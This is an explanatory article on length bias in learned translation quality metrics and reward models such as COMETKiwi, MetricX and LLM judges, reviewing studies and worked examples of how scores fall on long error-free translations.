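# Do learned quality metrics stay valid on long outputs? Length and distribution shift in quality-estimation and reward models

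## What learned quality metrics are and what it means for them to be valid on long text

A learned quality metric is a model trained on human-rated texts to predict how good a new text is. Machine translation relies heavily on such metrics because human evaluation is slow and expensive. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues point out in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) that strong new models now appear monthly, too fast for regular human studies to keep up. Developers of general language models use a similar model, called a reward model, to train a text generator or pick the best of its outputs. In translation, most of the human ratings used to build these metrics describe single sentences. People now often want to score paragraphs or whole documents, and a metric that tracks the quality of single sentences may not track the quality of longer texts.

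Suppose a system translates a five-paragraph English article into German, and a developer scores the whole translation at once with a metric trained on rated sentences. It gets 78 out of 100. The developer then scores the paragraphs one at a time and gets an average of 88. The gap might come from a real flaw that shows only across paragraphs, such as a name that changes spelling halfway through, or it might come only from the length of the input. The developer can't tell which from the two scores alone.

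Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, built a small version of this case in which the answer is known. They took professional translations that they treated as error-free and used the first five segments of each document. A segment is the unit that raters score, here one or two sentences. They scored the first segment alone, then the first two together, and so on up to all five. Each added segment was correct, so the score should not have fallen, but it fell for all four scorers they tested.

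### How a learned metric works

COMETKiwi is one of the most common learned quality metrics. It does quality estimation (QE), which means it scores a translation using only the source text and the translation itself. A reference-based metric also needs a human translation for comparison, which most new text doesn't have.

*CometKiwi* (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that joins the translation and source into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and feeds it to a pretrained encoder, a network that has learned from large amounts of multilingual text to turn each token into a vector reflecting its context. Each layer of the encoder produces its own set of vectors, and the model takes a learned weighted sum across the layers. It keeps only the vector for a special marker at the start of the sequence and passes it through a small two-layer network that outputs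 one number, ŷ. Training adjusts the weights to reduce ½(y − ŷ)², where y is the human score. Everything that affects the score therefore has to pass through one vector of fixed size, whether the input is a sentence or a page.

The model first learned from 657,000 examples in 24 language pairs, taken from the 2017 to 2019 campaigns of WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, which runs yearly competitions for translation systems and metrics. Each example had a direct assessment (DA), a single human rating from 0 to 100. The model was then fine-tuned on more DA ratings and on error annotations. *Scaling up COMETKIWI* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) reported a successor whose correlation with human judgements was up to 10 points higher, but the 2022 model is still a standard baseline, and most of the length studies use it.

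MetricX-24, from Google, follows the same general recipe but uses a larger network, mT5. A single model accepts a source, a reference or both, and "MetricX-24 QE" is that model run without the reference. Its training also has two stages, first on DA ratings and then on a mixture of DA ratings and error-based scores. Its output runs from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst). The developers add a small share of synthetic examples to cover failures that are rare in real data, such as a fluent translation of some other text. According to the model card, Google's *MetricX-24 (XXL)*, the public release was also trained on synthetic examples that were not ready in time for the WMT competition. These are perfect translations of several sentences at once, included to reduce the model's "bias against longer translations". Google's team therefore knew of the problem in 2024.

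An LLM judge is a general language model that, without this training, is prompted to give a rating or list errors. Mrozinski, Kang and colleagues (2025) tried both kinds in *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation*. The prompt known as GEMBA-DA asks for a number from 0 to 100. EAPrompt asks the model to list major and minor errors, and a short program then adds them up, here counting a major error as eight minor ones. If the model's answer goes wrong and lists no errors, the program cannot distinguish it from a verdict of "perfect". A nonsensical translation may also score better than a flawed but readable one, because the model may list one major error for the first and several for the second. An LLM judge isn't fine-tuned on rated sentences, so that training can't mislead it on longer text, but a judge that adds up errors still uses the arithmetic of the human scheme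 it copies.

### The human scores behind the metrics

That scheme is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). In the version that Freitag, Foster and colleagues set out in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), professional translators mark each error in a segment and give it a category and a severity. A minor error costs 1 point and a major error 5. Minor punctuation slips cost 0.1, and a segment too garbled to annotate costs 25. The weight of 5 was an empirical choice: the researchers tried values from 1 to 10 and found that 5 gave the best balance between stable system rankings and the power to tell systems apart. The score of a segment is the sum of its penalties, averaged over annotators. (Some later papers write the same penalties as negative numbers.)

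An MQM score is a sum of error penalties, so it grows with the amount of text. Freitag and colleagues told annotators to mark at most five errors per segment, "to temper the effect of long segments", which also made 25 the worst possible score. That limit rarely matters much for single sentences. WMT has since moved to longer segments, where human MQM scores can exceed 25, so Juraska and colleagues removed the 25-point limit from the newest MetricX.

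*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a translation that scores −10 for two major errors. Repeating both the source and the translation changes the score to −20, although the translation is no worse. Similarly, five minor errors spread over five paragraphs receive the same penalty as one major mistranslation in a five-word sentence. Dividing the penalty by text length gives the error density, which is the same for the original and doubled texts.

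A metric that accurately predicts MQM sums should give longer texts worse scores if they contain more errors. The lower score reflects bias only if the extra errors are absent or the score drops by more than they warrant. Zhang and colleagues therefore started from translations they could treat as error-free.

Kocmi and colleagues proposed Error Span Annotation (ESA) partly to avoid scoring translations by adding up errors. Annotators mark each error as major or minor, without categorising it, and then score the whole segment from 0 to 100 with their marks still visible. According to Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025), the scale used at WMT in 2025 had four labelled points: 0 for "broken", 33 for "flawed", 66 for "good" and 100 for "perfect". A newer variant, *Contrastive ESA* (2026), shows annotators several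 translations of the same source together and ties scores to the amount of editing needed, so that 85 or more means little or no proofreading and 25 to 40 means a major rewrite. An ESA score cannot fall below 0 however long the text is, but this does not establish that a single score for a long passage reflects the quality of the whole document.

The newest learned metrics predict both kinds of score. MetricX-25, for example, predicts either an MQM or an ESA score for the same translation, depending on the label in its input. To interpret its output on a long text, readers need to know which label was used, because MQM scores grow with the number of errors, while ESA scores stay within a fixed range.

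### How much text the ratings and the models cover

Juraska and colleagues report that before 2024, the only WMT data with paragraph-level ratings was the 2023 English–German set, and all other ratings were sentence-level. The WMT ratings used to train COMETKiwi end in 2021. The public MetricX-24 was trained on ratings up to 2022, so by their account it had no human ratings of paragraphs, and what it learned about longer passages came from its synthetic examples.

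Scorers are also limited by their context window, the largest number of tokens they can process at once. Mrozinski and colleagues note that COMETKiwi's window is 512 tokens, shared between source and translation. The source texts in their English and Japanese test data average 138 tokens and 4.3 sentences, or about 32 tokens a sentence. If the translation takes up about as many tokens as the source, the window is full after about eight such sentences, so many five-paragraph articles would not fit.

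Zhang and colleagues also give a window of 512 tokens for MetricX-24 QE, but the documentation of mbrs, a third-party library that can run the metric, gives a limit of 1,536 tokens for the total input. The smaller figure may be a limit per text, since MetricX-24 can take three texts (source, translation and reference) and 1,536 is three times 512. If so, the model can accept more than 512 tokens in total, but still only a few paragraphs.

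| Scorer | Underlying model | Human ratings used in training | Output | Input limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMETKiwi (2022) | InfoXLM, in the public version | DA, with MQM in some versions | One number, higher is better | 512 tokens for source and translation together |
| MetricX-24 QE | mT5 | DA and MQM, plus synthetic examples | 0 (best) to 25 (worst) | 512 tokens, possibly per text |
| MetricX-25 | Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | DA and MQM up to 2023, plus synthetic examples | MQM without an upper limit, or ESA | 4,096 tokens in training |
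| LLM judge on Gemma 3 | Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | No fine-tuning on ratings | 0 to 100, or a list of errors | Up to 128,000 tokens |

A metric's input window and its training ratings cause different problems on long text. Text outside the window cannot affect the score, so an error there is not penalized. Text inside the window does affect the score, but the model may have had no rated examples of that length to learn from. Zhang and colleagues excluded every document whose first five segments exceeded 500 tokens, so truncation cannot explain the falling scores in their experiment. A larger window solves only the first problem. MetricX-25 accepts 4,096 tokens, but nearly all its human ratings are still of sentences.

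What counts as "long" varies across studies from about 100 tokens to several thousand. The average text in Mrozinski and colleagues' data is a short paragraph, and texts in the longest group have 512 to 1,024 source tokens. Zhang and colleagues use passages of up to 500 tokens in their main experiments, and add test sets with segments of up to 1,000 and 2,000 tokens to examine score distributions. A metric that holds up on "long" text in one paper may therefore have been tested only on texts of about 100 tokens.

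### What people use the scores for, and three senses of validity

Developers use these scores in four main ways. They compare translation systems by their average score on a test set. They filter training data by discarding pairs of source and translation that score badly. They rerank by generating several candidate translations of a text and keeping the one with the highest score (also called best-of-N selection). And they train systems by reinforcement learning, using the score as the reward, so the system shifts towards whatever raises it. In reranking and reinforcement learning, the metric serves as a reward model. Reward models for general text usually learn from people's choices between two answers rather than from error counts, so their scores may relate to length differently.

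These uses lean on different properties of the score, and a blanket statement that a metric "works" or "fails" on documents hides the difference.

Filtering needs scores that are comparable across lengths, so that two texts of equal quality get equal scores even if one is a sentence and the other a page. If a metric scores long texts lower than short texts of the same quality, a fixed threshold discards good long translations and keeps mediocre short ones, and the next system trains on mostly short text. Comparability alone doesn't make a metric useful, since a scorer that returned 80 for every input would be perfectly comparable across lengths.

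Reranking requires a metric to rank candidate translations of the same source correctly. A penalty that depends only on source length does no harm, because it lowers every candidate's score by the same amount. A penalty on translation length can change the ranking. One candidate may be shorter because it is concise and another because it has dropped a sentence, so a metric that favors short translations will sometimes pick the wrong one. Reinforcement learning also requires outputs for the same source to be ranked correctly, and errors matter more there because training steadily pushes the system toward outputs that the metric overrates.

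A metric used to compare systems must rank them correctly, which is usually the easiest of these demands to meet. All the systems translate the same documents, so a shared penalty cancels again, and the metric's random errors on individual documents tend to average out. But Zhang and colleagues point out that when penalties are summed, the longest segments dominate the average, so a system's rank may depend largely on how it handled a few long texts.

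A scorer that judged every translation perfectly but then subtracted one point for each sentence in the source would still rank candidates and systems correctly, because translations of the same source would all lose the same number of points. However, its scores would not be comparable across sources of different lengths, and a developer who used them to filter data would discard good translations of long sources.

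Real metrics can also be good at ranking systems but worse at scoring individual segments. Lavie and colleagues found that strong LLM-based scorers were the best at ranking systems on WMT's 2025 test set, which had longer texts than those of earlier years. The same type of scorer did less well on individual segments, where three older baselines that measure similarity to a reference translation did best. The organisers call that result surprising and have no settled explanation. Length may have contributed, but the texts were also harder and the languages more varied than before, so the finding doesn't show what caused the difference. To a smaller extent, MetricX-25 also improved on one task and got worse on the other. On the English–German data of WMT24, without references, it agreed with human raters on individual segments more often than MetricX-24 did (54.8 per cent against 52.6), but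 it scored lower for ranking systems (85.4 against 87.8). Juraska and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per experiment, so such small differences deserve some caution.

WMT's two main measures also don't test whether a score of 80 means the same for a sentence as for a page. The segment-level measure compares how a metric and human raters order the translations of each source. The system-level measure compares how they order pairs of systems. A metric could therefore do well on both and still score every long document too low.

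## Why a scorer trained on short text can misjudge long text

Zhang and colleagues define length bias as the gap between a metric's average prediction and the true quality at a given length:

Bias(l) = E[predicted quality] − true quality

Here l is a length, and E is the average over all pairs of source and translation of that length and the same true quality. A negative value means that the metric underrates texts of length l. Suppose a metric gives perfect one-sentence translations an average of 95 out of 100, and perfect five-sentence translations an average of 89. Its bias is −5 at one sentence and −11 at five. The change in bias between the two lengths is the problem, since a constant bias of −5 would do little harm because a developer could add 5 points to every score.

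Machine-learning models usually make meaningful predictions only on inputs that resemble their training data, as Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) warn in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, an early research agenda for learned reward models. With long text, at least four things can go wrong, and they don't all shift the score in the same direction.

### Text that doesn't fit in the window

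An error beyond a scorer's 512-token window cannot lower the score, so a translation that gets much worse on its second page may score as well as one that stays good throughout.

Dropping text can also make the rest look worse than it is, depending on where the software cuts. Suppose a model joins a 500-token translation and its 500-token source, with the translation first. If the software keeps only the first 512 tokens, the model gets the whole translation but only about 12 tokens of the source, so nearly everything in the translation looks made up. If the software instead shortens each text to 256 tokens, the model gets two roughly matching halves, and its score describes only the first half of the document. The end of one half may still have no counterpart in the other, because a source and its translation rarely use the same number of tokens per sentence.

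Koneru, Huck and colleagues (2025) argue in *Quality-Aware Decoding* that metrics such as COMET cannot reliably score a translation while the system is still producing it, because they were not trained on partial translations. A scorer trained on complete translations may treat the missing half of a sentence as an omission, even if the first half is flawless. The paper is about unfinished output, not truncated documents, but a truncated document gives the scorer the same kind of incomplete input.

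If truncation is the cause, the scorer should work normally until the input exceeds its context window. In longer inputs, errors past the limit should not affect the score. A developer can check this by putting a gross mistranslation into the last paragraph and scoring the text again. If the score is exactly the same, the model never received that paragraph.

### Long perfect translations are rare

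Suppose a translation system gets each sentence entirely right with probability 0.7, and errors in different sentences are independent. The probability that every sentence is correct is then 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, for a five-sentence text and 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03, for a ten-sentence text. A metric trained on this system's output can become more accurate by predicting more mistakes in longer texts, even when a particular text shows no sign of any.

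Assuming independence exaggerates the effect, because errors cluster in difficult texts and in the output of weak systems. Suppose each sentence has a 0.9 chance of being error-free in half the documents and a 0.5 chance in the other half. The average is still 0.7, but about 31 per cent of five-sentence texts and 17 per cent of ten-sentence texts are perfect. Perfect texts still become rarer with length, but more slowly than they would if errors were independent.

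Real ratings fit this pattern, though they are hard to interpret. Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024), in *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, measured the share of translations in which annotators had marked no errors. For English–German, it fell from 51.5 per cent in the 2022 WMT data to 25.4 per cent in 2023, when WMT switched that language pair from sentences to paragraphs. Length may not explain the whole fall, because the share for Chinese–English also fell, from 46.4 to 19.1 per cent, and that pair did not switch to paragraphs. The texts and systems also changed between the two years, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of length.

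*Training and Meta-Evaluating Machine Translation Evaluation Metrics at the Paragraph Level* (2023) reports that fewer pairs of translations have tied MQM scores as paragraphs get longer. This hints that fewer long translations are perfect, since two perfect translations always tie. Zhang and colleagues examined the training data of MetricX-24 QE directly and found very few long error-free examples.

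Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, ran an experiment that suggests a metric would pick up such a pattern, although they varied the language pair and not the length. They removed the lowest-scoring quarter of the English–Chinese examples from COMET's training data, retrained the model, and scored the same test translations as before. The average score rose from 0.770 to 0.789. When they removed the highest-scoring quarter instead, it fell to 0.751. The scores changed because the model had been trained on better or worse English–Chinese translations.

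Removing the low English–Chinese scores also raised the average for English–German, from 0.770 to 0.783, so the model had not learned a separate average for each language pair. Still, a text's length is at least as easy to detect as its language, and there is no obvious reason why a model that learns typical scores for different languages wouldn't also learn them for different lengths.

Zouhar and colleagues also used COMETKiwi to score empty translations, which are equally useless whatever the source. The average score was 0.315 from English into German but 0.537 from German into English, and scores also varied between sources within the same language pair. Because there was no translation to assess, only the source could have caused these differences.

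### Sums, averages and densities

Whether a long text is better or worse than a short one can depend on the unit of measurement. With the MQM penalty of 5 points for a major error, the total penalty and the penalty per sentence give different answers:

| Translation | Total penalty | Penalty per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence with a major error | 5 | 5 |
| The same sentence followed by four perfect ones | 5 | 1 |
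| Five sentences with a major error in each | 25 | 5 |
| Five perfect sentences | 0 | 0 |

Adding perfect sentences to a flawed one lowers the average error per sentence without changing the total error. If the added sentences are equally flawed, the total rises while the average stays the same. Error density behaves much like this average.

An overall rating from 0 to 100 may not follow either rule, because the rater has to decide how much one bad sentence should lower the rating of an otherwise good page. MetricX-24 was trained on both overall ratings and error penalties, so it isn't clear in advance which unit its scores will follow on a long text. Perfect translations avoid this ambiguity because their penalty is zero in both columns.

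A scorer's false alarms also add up as the scored unit gets longer, even if their rate stays the same. An LLM judge that wrongly marks one minor error in every five sentences, on average, would have an expected false penalty of 0.2 MQM points for one sentence and 1 point for five. On the 100-point scale that Zhang and colleagues use, one MQM point equals 4, so a perfect sentence would lose 0.8 points and a perfect five-sentence passage would lose 4. Dividing the penalty by the number of sentences would remove the difference.

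However, averaging token scores can understate a serious error in a long text. Koneru and colleagues trained a model to classify each token of a translation as good or bad. They reasoned that a raw count of bad tokens would need adjusting for length, so they averaged the log probability that each token was good. With this kind of average, a wrong dosage in a medical leaflet lowers the score far more in a ten-token sentence than in a 500-token text, although it may harm the patient just as much.

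A mismatch of units can also make a metric understate how bad a text is. Ten major errors on a page add up to 50 MQM points, but MetricX-24 scores stop at 25, so they cannot reflect the full penalty. The same metric can thus underrate perfect long translations and overrate terrible ones, and a developer who checked only its average score at each length might miss both problems.

### Errors that exist only across sentences

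German has a formal and an informal word for "you". A letter that switches between them halfway through is badly translated, even if each of its sentences would be fine alone. A translation that uses one word for a technical term in the first paragraph and another in the fourth has the same problem.

A metric trained on single sentences has had no chance to learn about such errors. Letting the human raters read the whole document doesn't help much. A rater might notice the switch and mark the second "you" as an error, but the training example would then pair an acceptable sentence with a low score that nothing in the sentence explains, so the score would only add noise to the training data.

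Leike and colleagues make a similar point about an imagined system that writes fantasy novels. People can judge spelling, fluency and tone in short passages, but they cannot judge plot and character development one paragraph at a time. If this is right, collecting more paragraph ratings would make a metric better at scoring paragraphs but not at scoring the coherence of a whole book. Leike and colleagues suggest collecting feedback at several levels and training a reward model with matching levels.

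A metric that misses these errors scores long translations too high, so missing them cannot explain why scores fall on perfect translations. It can partly hide that fall, however. A real document with inconsistent terms deserves a somewhat lower score than its sentences do separately. A metric that penalizes length will lower the score anyway, so the result may look right even though the metric missed the inconsistency. To test whether a metric detects such errors, a developer would have to compare its scores on two versions of the same document, one consistent and one not, with every sentence acceptable in both.

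### How sensible prediction can penalise perfect text

It may seem that a scorer must be badly built if its score falls as someone adds perfect sentences. It needn't be. Training usually minimises the squared difference between the prediction and the human score, and the best prediction under this rule is the average human score for texts that look alike to the model. When a text gives only uncertain evidence about its quality, the best guess lies somewhere between that evidence and the average for similar texts. Statisticians call this shrinkage. In a simple case,

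predicted penalty = w × evidence + (1 − w) × average penalty for that length

where the evidence is the true penalty plus random noise. The weight w that minimises squared error is the variance of the true penalties divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the noise. Clear evidence gives a w close to 1, and poor evidence moves the prediction towards the average.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose w is 0.6 and translations have an average penalty of 1 MQM point per sentence. For a perfect text, the evidence averages 0, so only the second term remains.

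| Sentences | Average penalty at that length | Predicted penalty for a perfect text | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 98.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 96.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.0 | 92.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.0 | 84.0 |

The perfect text loses 6.4 points between one sentence and five, yet the scorer is right on average at every length. Among all five-sentence texts, the true penalty averages 5, and the predictions also average 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5. Perfect texts get a predicted penalty of 2 instead of 0, while texts with a true penalty of 10 get 8. These errors cancel in the average, so a developer who compared average predictions with average human scores would not detect them. The bias appears only when true quality is held fixed, as in the definition of Bias(l).

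This scorer minimizes squared error on texts like its training data, but it is misleading for comparing texts of different lengths. A single sentence with two minor errors gets a predicted penalty of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 = 1.6, and so a score of 93.6, while the perfect five-sentence passage gets 92.0. A filter that discards everything below 93 would keep the flawed sentence and discard the perfect passage.

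Zhang and colleagues accept that longer texts are more likely to contain small imperfections, but argue that the drops they measured, up to 13.5 points for one LLM judge, are far too large for that to explain. In the shrinkage example, scores fall even though the texts have no imperfections. For the drop to reach 13.5 points there, the average penalty would have to be about 2.1 points per sentence with w at 0.6, or w would have to be only about 0.16 with an average penalty of 1 point. But that judge worked from a prompt with a few examples and had no fine-tuning on rated translations, so accumulated false alarms are a more natural explanation for its drop than a learned average.

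The example also assumes the scorer has learned the average penalty at each length. A metric trained on sentences can learn at most how penalties differ between short and long sentences, and must extrapolate from that to paragraphs. The extrapolation might be linear, as in the table, or it might level off or bend unpredictably.

There is some indirect evidence that metrics pull the scores of good translations down from the top of the scale. Agrawal and colleagues found that 9 of the 15 metrics they tested scored error-free translations below 0.99 out of 1. Shrinkage would produce this result, but it can't explain all nine cases, because they include BLEU and chrF, which compare words or characters with a reference translation and learn nothing from human ratings. For the learned metrics among the nine, the researchers suspect that the cause is simpler and lies in training on overall ratings,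 which often disagree with MQM.

### Which biases cancel when translations share a source

A little algebra separates the penalties that can change a ranking from those that cannot. Let q(x, y) be the true quality of translation y for source x, and let the scorer subtract a penalty b(x) that depends only on the source:

score(x, y) = q(x, y) − b(x)

For two translations A and B of this source, b(x) drops out of the difference between their scores, which is q(x, A) − q(x, B). If the scorer instead subtracts c points for every token of the translation, the difference becomes

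q(x, A) − q(x, B) − c × (length of A − length of B)

and the better translation wins only if its advantage in quality is greater than the penalty for its extra length.

Suppose the source has 100 tokens. Translation A has 120 tokens and a true quality of 90, and translation B has 100 tokens and a true quality of 88. A penalty of 0.2 points per source token takes 20 points off both, so A scores higher, 70 to 68. The same penalty per translation token takes 24 points off A and 20 off B, so B scores higher, 68 to 66.

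In the shrinkage example, the ranking can depend on whether the average penalty is based on the length of the source or of the translation. Suppose one candidate is a perfect five-sentence translation, and another omits a minor sentence and deserves a penalty of 1. If the average depends on source length, the predicted penalties are 2.0 and 2.6, and the complete translation wins. If it depends on translation length, the incomplete translation's shorter length lowers its predicted penalty to 2.2, while the complete one stays at 2.0. If the scorer also misses the omission, the incomplete translation's predicted penalty drops to 1.6 and it wins.

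The argument also does not help with truncation. Two candidates that differ only after the cutoff get the same score because the model receives identical input for both.

In *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) built a scorer that shows the cancellation in practice. They trained it on human ratings, as usual, but gave it only the source text, so it assigns the same score to every translation of a source. They then entered it in the WMT 2023 comparison of metrics. On Chinese–English, with the translations of all sources pooled, it ranked fourth by correlation with human scores, ahead of COMET and GEMBA-MQM, an LLM judge based on GPT-4. When the researchers calculated the correlation separately for the translations of each source, the source-only scorer tied for last, and GEMBA-MQM rose from seventh place to joint first.

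Properties of the source predict a good part of the human score, so a metric can look better by learning them. Perrella and colleagues give a translation's length and its number of named entities as examples. Their ranking doesn't separate length from topic or difficulty, but it suggests that a length bias could improve a metric's standing in a pooled comparison. If human scores are lower for long texts on average, a metric that marks down every long text will correlate better with them, even though it unfairly penalises perfect long texts.

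*Training and Meta-Evaluating Machine Translation Evaluation Metrics at the Paragraph Level* found that a metric trained only on single sentences agreed with human ratings of paragraphs as closely as metrics trained on paragraphs did, even though the paragraphs were up to ten times longer than its training inputs. The study measured this agreement as paragraph length increased. A penalty shared by all paragraphs of a given length would cancel out when they are compared and leave the correlation at that length unchanged, which helps reconcile this result with the worries about long text. The result is encouraging for ranking paragraphs of the same length, but it doesn't show whether scores are comparable across lengths.

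Reranking usually involves candidates that are all fairly good, so even a small length bias could matter. If two candidates differ by only a point or two in true quality, a penalty of 0.2 points per token can reverse their order when the better one is ten tokens longer. Agrawal and colleagues measured rank correlation with human scores on the 2023 English–German paragraphs, using samples of equal size. For COMETKiwi, the correlation was 0.56 across all translations, 0.41 among translations of the same source, and 0.18 when none of those translations had a major error. For MetricX-23 QE, an earlier version of MetricX-24 QE, the figures were 0.68, 0.47 and 0.29. Some of this decline is unavoidable, since candidates for one source differ less in quality and are harder to rank. But narrowing the comparison doesn't always lower the correlation, since BLEU's rose from 0.19 across all translations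 to 0.30 among those of the same source.

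## Experiments that change length while holding quality fixed

A metric that scores long translations lower than short ones may be correct. *Investigating Length Issues in Document-level Machine Translation* (2025) tested two kinds of translation system on inputs of up to several thousand tokens. Translation quality fell as the input grew, and the systems translated sentences near the start of a document better than later ones. Because length and quality change together in ordinary system output, an experiment can isolate a metric's length bias only by keeping quality fixed while changing the length.

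To vary length while holding quality fixed, Zhang and colleagues used translations that should contain no errors at any length, and pairs of translations of the same source that differ in length but have roughly the same quality. In *Same evaluation, more tokens*, Domhan and Zhu (2025) gave LLM judges translations with known errors, split into smaller or larger pieces. The two studies seem to contradict each other, because scorers report too many errors in long texts in the first and too few in the second.

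### Growing an error-free passage

The passages that Zhang and colleagues lengthened from one segment to five came from WMT24++, a test set that extends the WMT24 data to 55 languages and dialects. The researchers used post-edits (translations corrected by a professional) from English into German, Chinese, Spanish, French, Japanese, Korean, Hindi, Arabic, Russian and Portuguese.

Two of the four scorers were the learned metrics MetricX-24 QE and COMETKiwi. The other two were LLM judges built on Google's Gemini. One was AutoMQM, a method in which a language model lists MQM errors. The other was prompted with three short examples: a translation with a major error, one with a minor error and one with none. The table shows the range of the drops across the ten languages, on the 100-point scale and in MQM points.

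| Scorer | Drop in score from one segment to five | Same drop in MQM points |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 QE | 4.0 to 8.0 | 1.0 to 2.0 |
| COMETKiwi | 1.5 to 5.6 | No direct equivalent |
| Gemini AutoMQM | 1.7 to 5.3 | 0.4 to 1.3 |
| Prompted Gemini | 1.8 to 8.5 | 0.5 to 2.1 |

A few documents with very large drops could lower the average score, so Zhang and colleagues also counted how many documents scored lower at five segments than at one. With MetricX-24 QE, about 80 per cent of the 472 documents did. The share was highest for Japanese, at 90.7 per cent, and lowest for Arabic, at 68.8 per cent.

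Scores fell for about 378 of the 472 documents. If a score were equally likely to rise or fall, about 236 would have fallen, give or take 11. The documents are not all independent, since each language has only 37 to 54 of them and the languages draw on the same collection of English texts. But even 40 falls in 50 independent documents would be very unlikely by chance.

The bigger worry is that the passages may have contained errors. For MetricX-24 QE, the whole drop is 1 or 2 MQM points over four added segments. One overlooked minor error in every two to four of those segments would explain it, and a careful annotator might well find that many in professional work. Zhang and colleagues argue that small imperfections can't explain the drops. Their argument is more convincing for the largest drop, 13.5 points, which lies outside the ranges in the table and would require nearly one minor error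 in every added segment.

Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence against hidden errors as the cause of the lower scores. When they retrained a MetricX-style model on penalties divided by length, its predictions depended much less on length. The test passages were the same as before, so any errors hidden in them should still have lowered the score.

The order of the segments could also explain the drop. Every passage began with the first segment of its document, and openings may differ from what follows. A news story often starts with a short, plain sentence, with names, numbers and quotations coming later. If the later segments are harder to judge, their scores would be lower even if length had no effect. Scoring segments two to five separately would settle this. If they do as well on their own as the first segment does, the drop must come from joining them.

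The same consideration may explain why scores did not fall for about a fifth of the documents. A headline or fragment can look like a doubtful translation until the next sentence clarifies it, in which case adding text should raise the score.

### Adding a single known error

Experiments can also hold quality fixed at a level below perfect. Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite translations so that each contained one new major or minor error in accuracy or fluency. They told the model not to introduce other errors or change the length much. The right penalty is 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one, however long the passage is.

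Such a test can distinguish a constant penalty for length from a weaker response to errors, which look alike in an average score. Suppose a clean five-segment passage scores 92 instead of 100, and adding a major error should take off another 20 points. If the score drops to 72, the metric penalizes length unfairly but still responds fully to errors. If it drops only to 80, as shrinkage would cause, the metric has also taken off only 12 points for the error instead of 20. In reranking, a weak response to errors does more harm than a constant penalty because it makes good and bad candidates harder to tell apart.

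Zhang and colleagues conclude that the metrics over-predict errors more and more as translations get longer, and that error-free text is no exception.

The reliability of the inserted errors depends on how well Gemini followed its instructions, and at least one example answer in the prompts is itself flawed. The example of a major accuracy error, a Chinese translation of a Japanese text about a baseball player, renders "the baseball world" as "the ninth round" twice but marks only the first as an error. If Gemini did the same, some passages labelled as having one error actually had two. Two of the scorers also run on Gemini models, so they may detect Gemini's errors more or less easily than those of an ordinary translation system.

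The researchers also compared QE with reference-based metrics. The first version of their paper recommends combining the two wherever a reference exists, to reduce the length bias. A reference should help, since it gives the metric direct evidence that a long translation is good. However, the test is easy if the reference and the scored text are two versions of the same translation, because nearly every word then matches. Most filtering and reranking also has no reference, so the remedy cannot be used there.

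### Shorter and longer translations of one source

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether metrics favour the shorter of two translations of the same source, a bias that can change a reranking and that tests on growing passages can't reveal. They collected pairs of translations with comparable quality but different lengths, and counted how often each metric scored the shorter one better. A metric with no length bias should do this in about half of the pairs. The averages for the learned metrics ranged from 50.4 to 60.4 per cent.

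The 2026 revision of the paper pools results for translation into and out of English across ten languages. It adds LLM judges of different sizes and xCOMET-XL, a learned metric that also marks translation errors. In the table, a tie counts as half a win for the shorter candidate.

| Scorer | Usable pairs | Ties | Shorter candidate scored better |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 QE | 1,759 | 0.5% | 54.2% |
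| COMETKiwi | 1,759 | 0.0% | 55.3% |
| xCOMET-XL | 1,759 | 0.0% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 731 | 14.5% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 940 | 18.2% | 49.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,759 | 11.7% | 41.5% |

All three learned metrics slightly favour shorter translations. On 1,759 independent pairs, a neutral metric would usually fall within about 2.3 percentage points of 50 per cent, so this bias is probably real. The same source texts may recur across languages, however, in which case the pairs are not fully independent and the result is less certain. Gemini 2.5 Flash favours longer translations, and its bias is larger than that of any learned metric.

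The treatment of ties strongly affects the results for the LLM judges. They add up a few whole-number penalties, so two candidates often get the same total. If every tie counted as a loss for the shorter candidate, Qwen's figure would fall from 49.5 to 40.4 per cent, and a neutral judge would seem to favour long translations. Gemini's figure would fall to 35.7 per cent. Gemini's preference for long translations does not depend on how ties are counted, since its figure is still only 40.4 per cent when they are left out.

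The Llama and Qwen results provide little evidence about long text because many of the longest texts had to be excluded. Both models are small, and they often failed to return a list of errors that the software could read. Llama succeeded for about 58 per cent of the candidates and Qwen for about 69 per cent, and a pair was usable only if both of its candidates succeeded. Failures were more common on longer texts, but within a pair the longer candidate was no more likely to fail than the shorter one, so the failures don't bias the comparison between them.

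#### Variation between languages

The first version of the paper reports results by language for MetricX-24 QE and COMETKiwi, and these are much less consistent than the pooled figures. Among pairs that differed in length by at least 2.5 per cent, MetricX-24 QE gave the shorter translation the better score in 70.9 per cent of cases from English into Arabic, but in only 36.1 per cent from Chinese into English. On the same 116 pairs of translations from Hindi into English, MetricX-24 QE scored the shorter one better in 75.9 per cent of cases and COMETKiwi in 42.2 per cent.

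With two metrics, ten languages and two directions, there are 40 such figures, each based on 81 to 116 pairs. With that many pairs, a neutral metric would usually land between about 40 and 60 per cent. By this standard, 16 of the 40 figures lean clearly towards the shorter translation, one leans clearly towards the longer, and 23 can't be told apart from chance. A neutral metric should produce only about two clear results in 40, so the tendency is real. But it isn't a fixed penalty for each extra token, because then all the figures would lean the same way.

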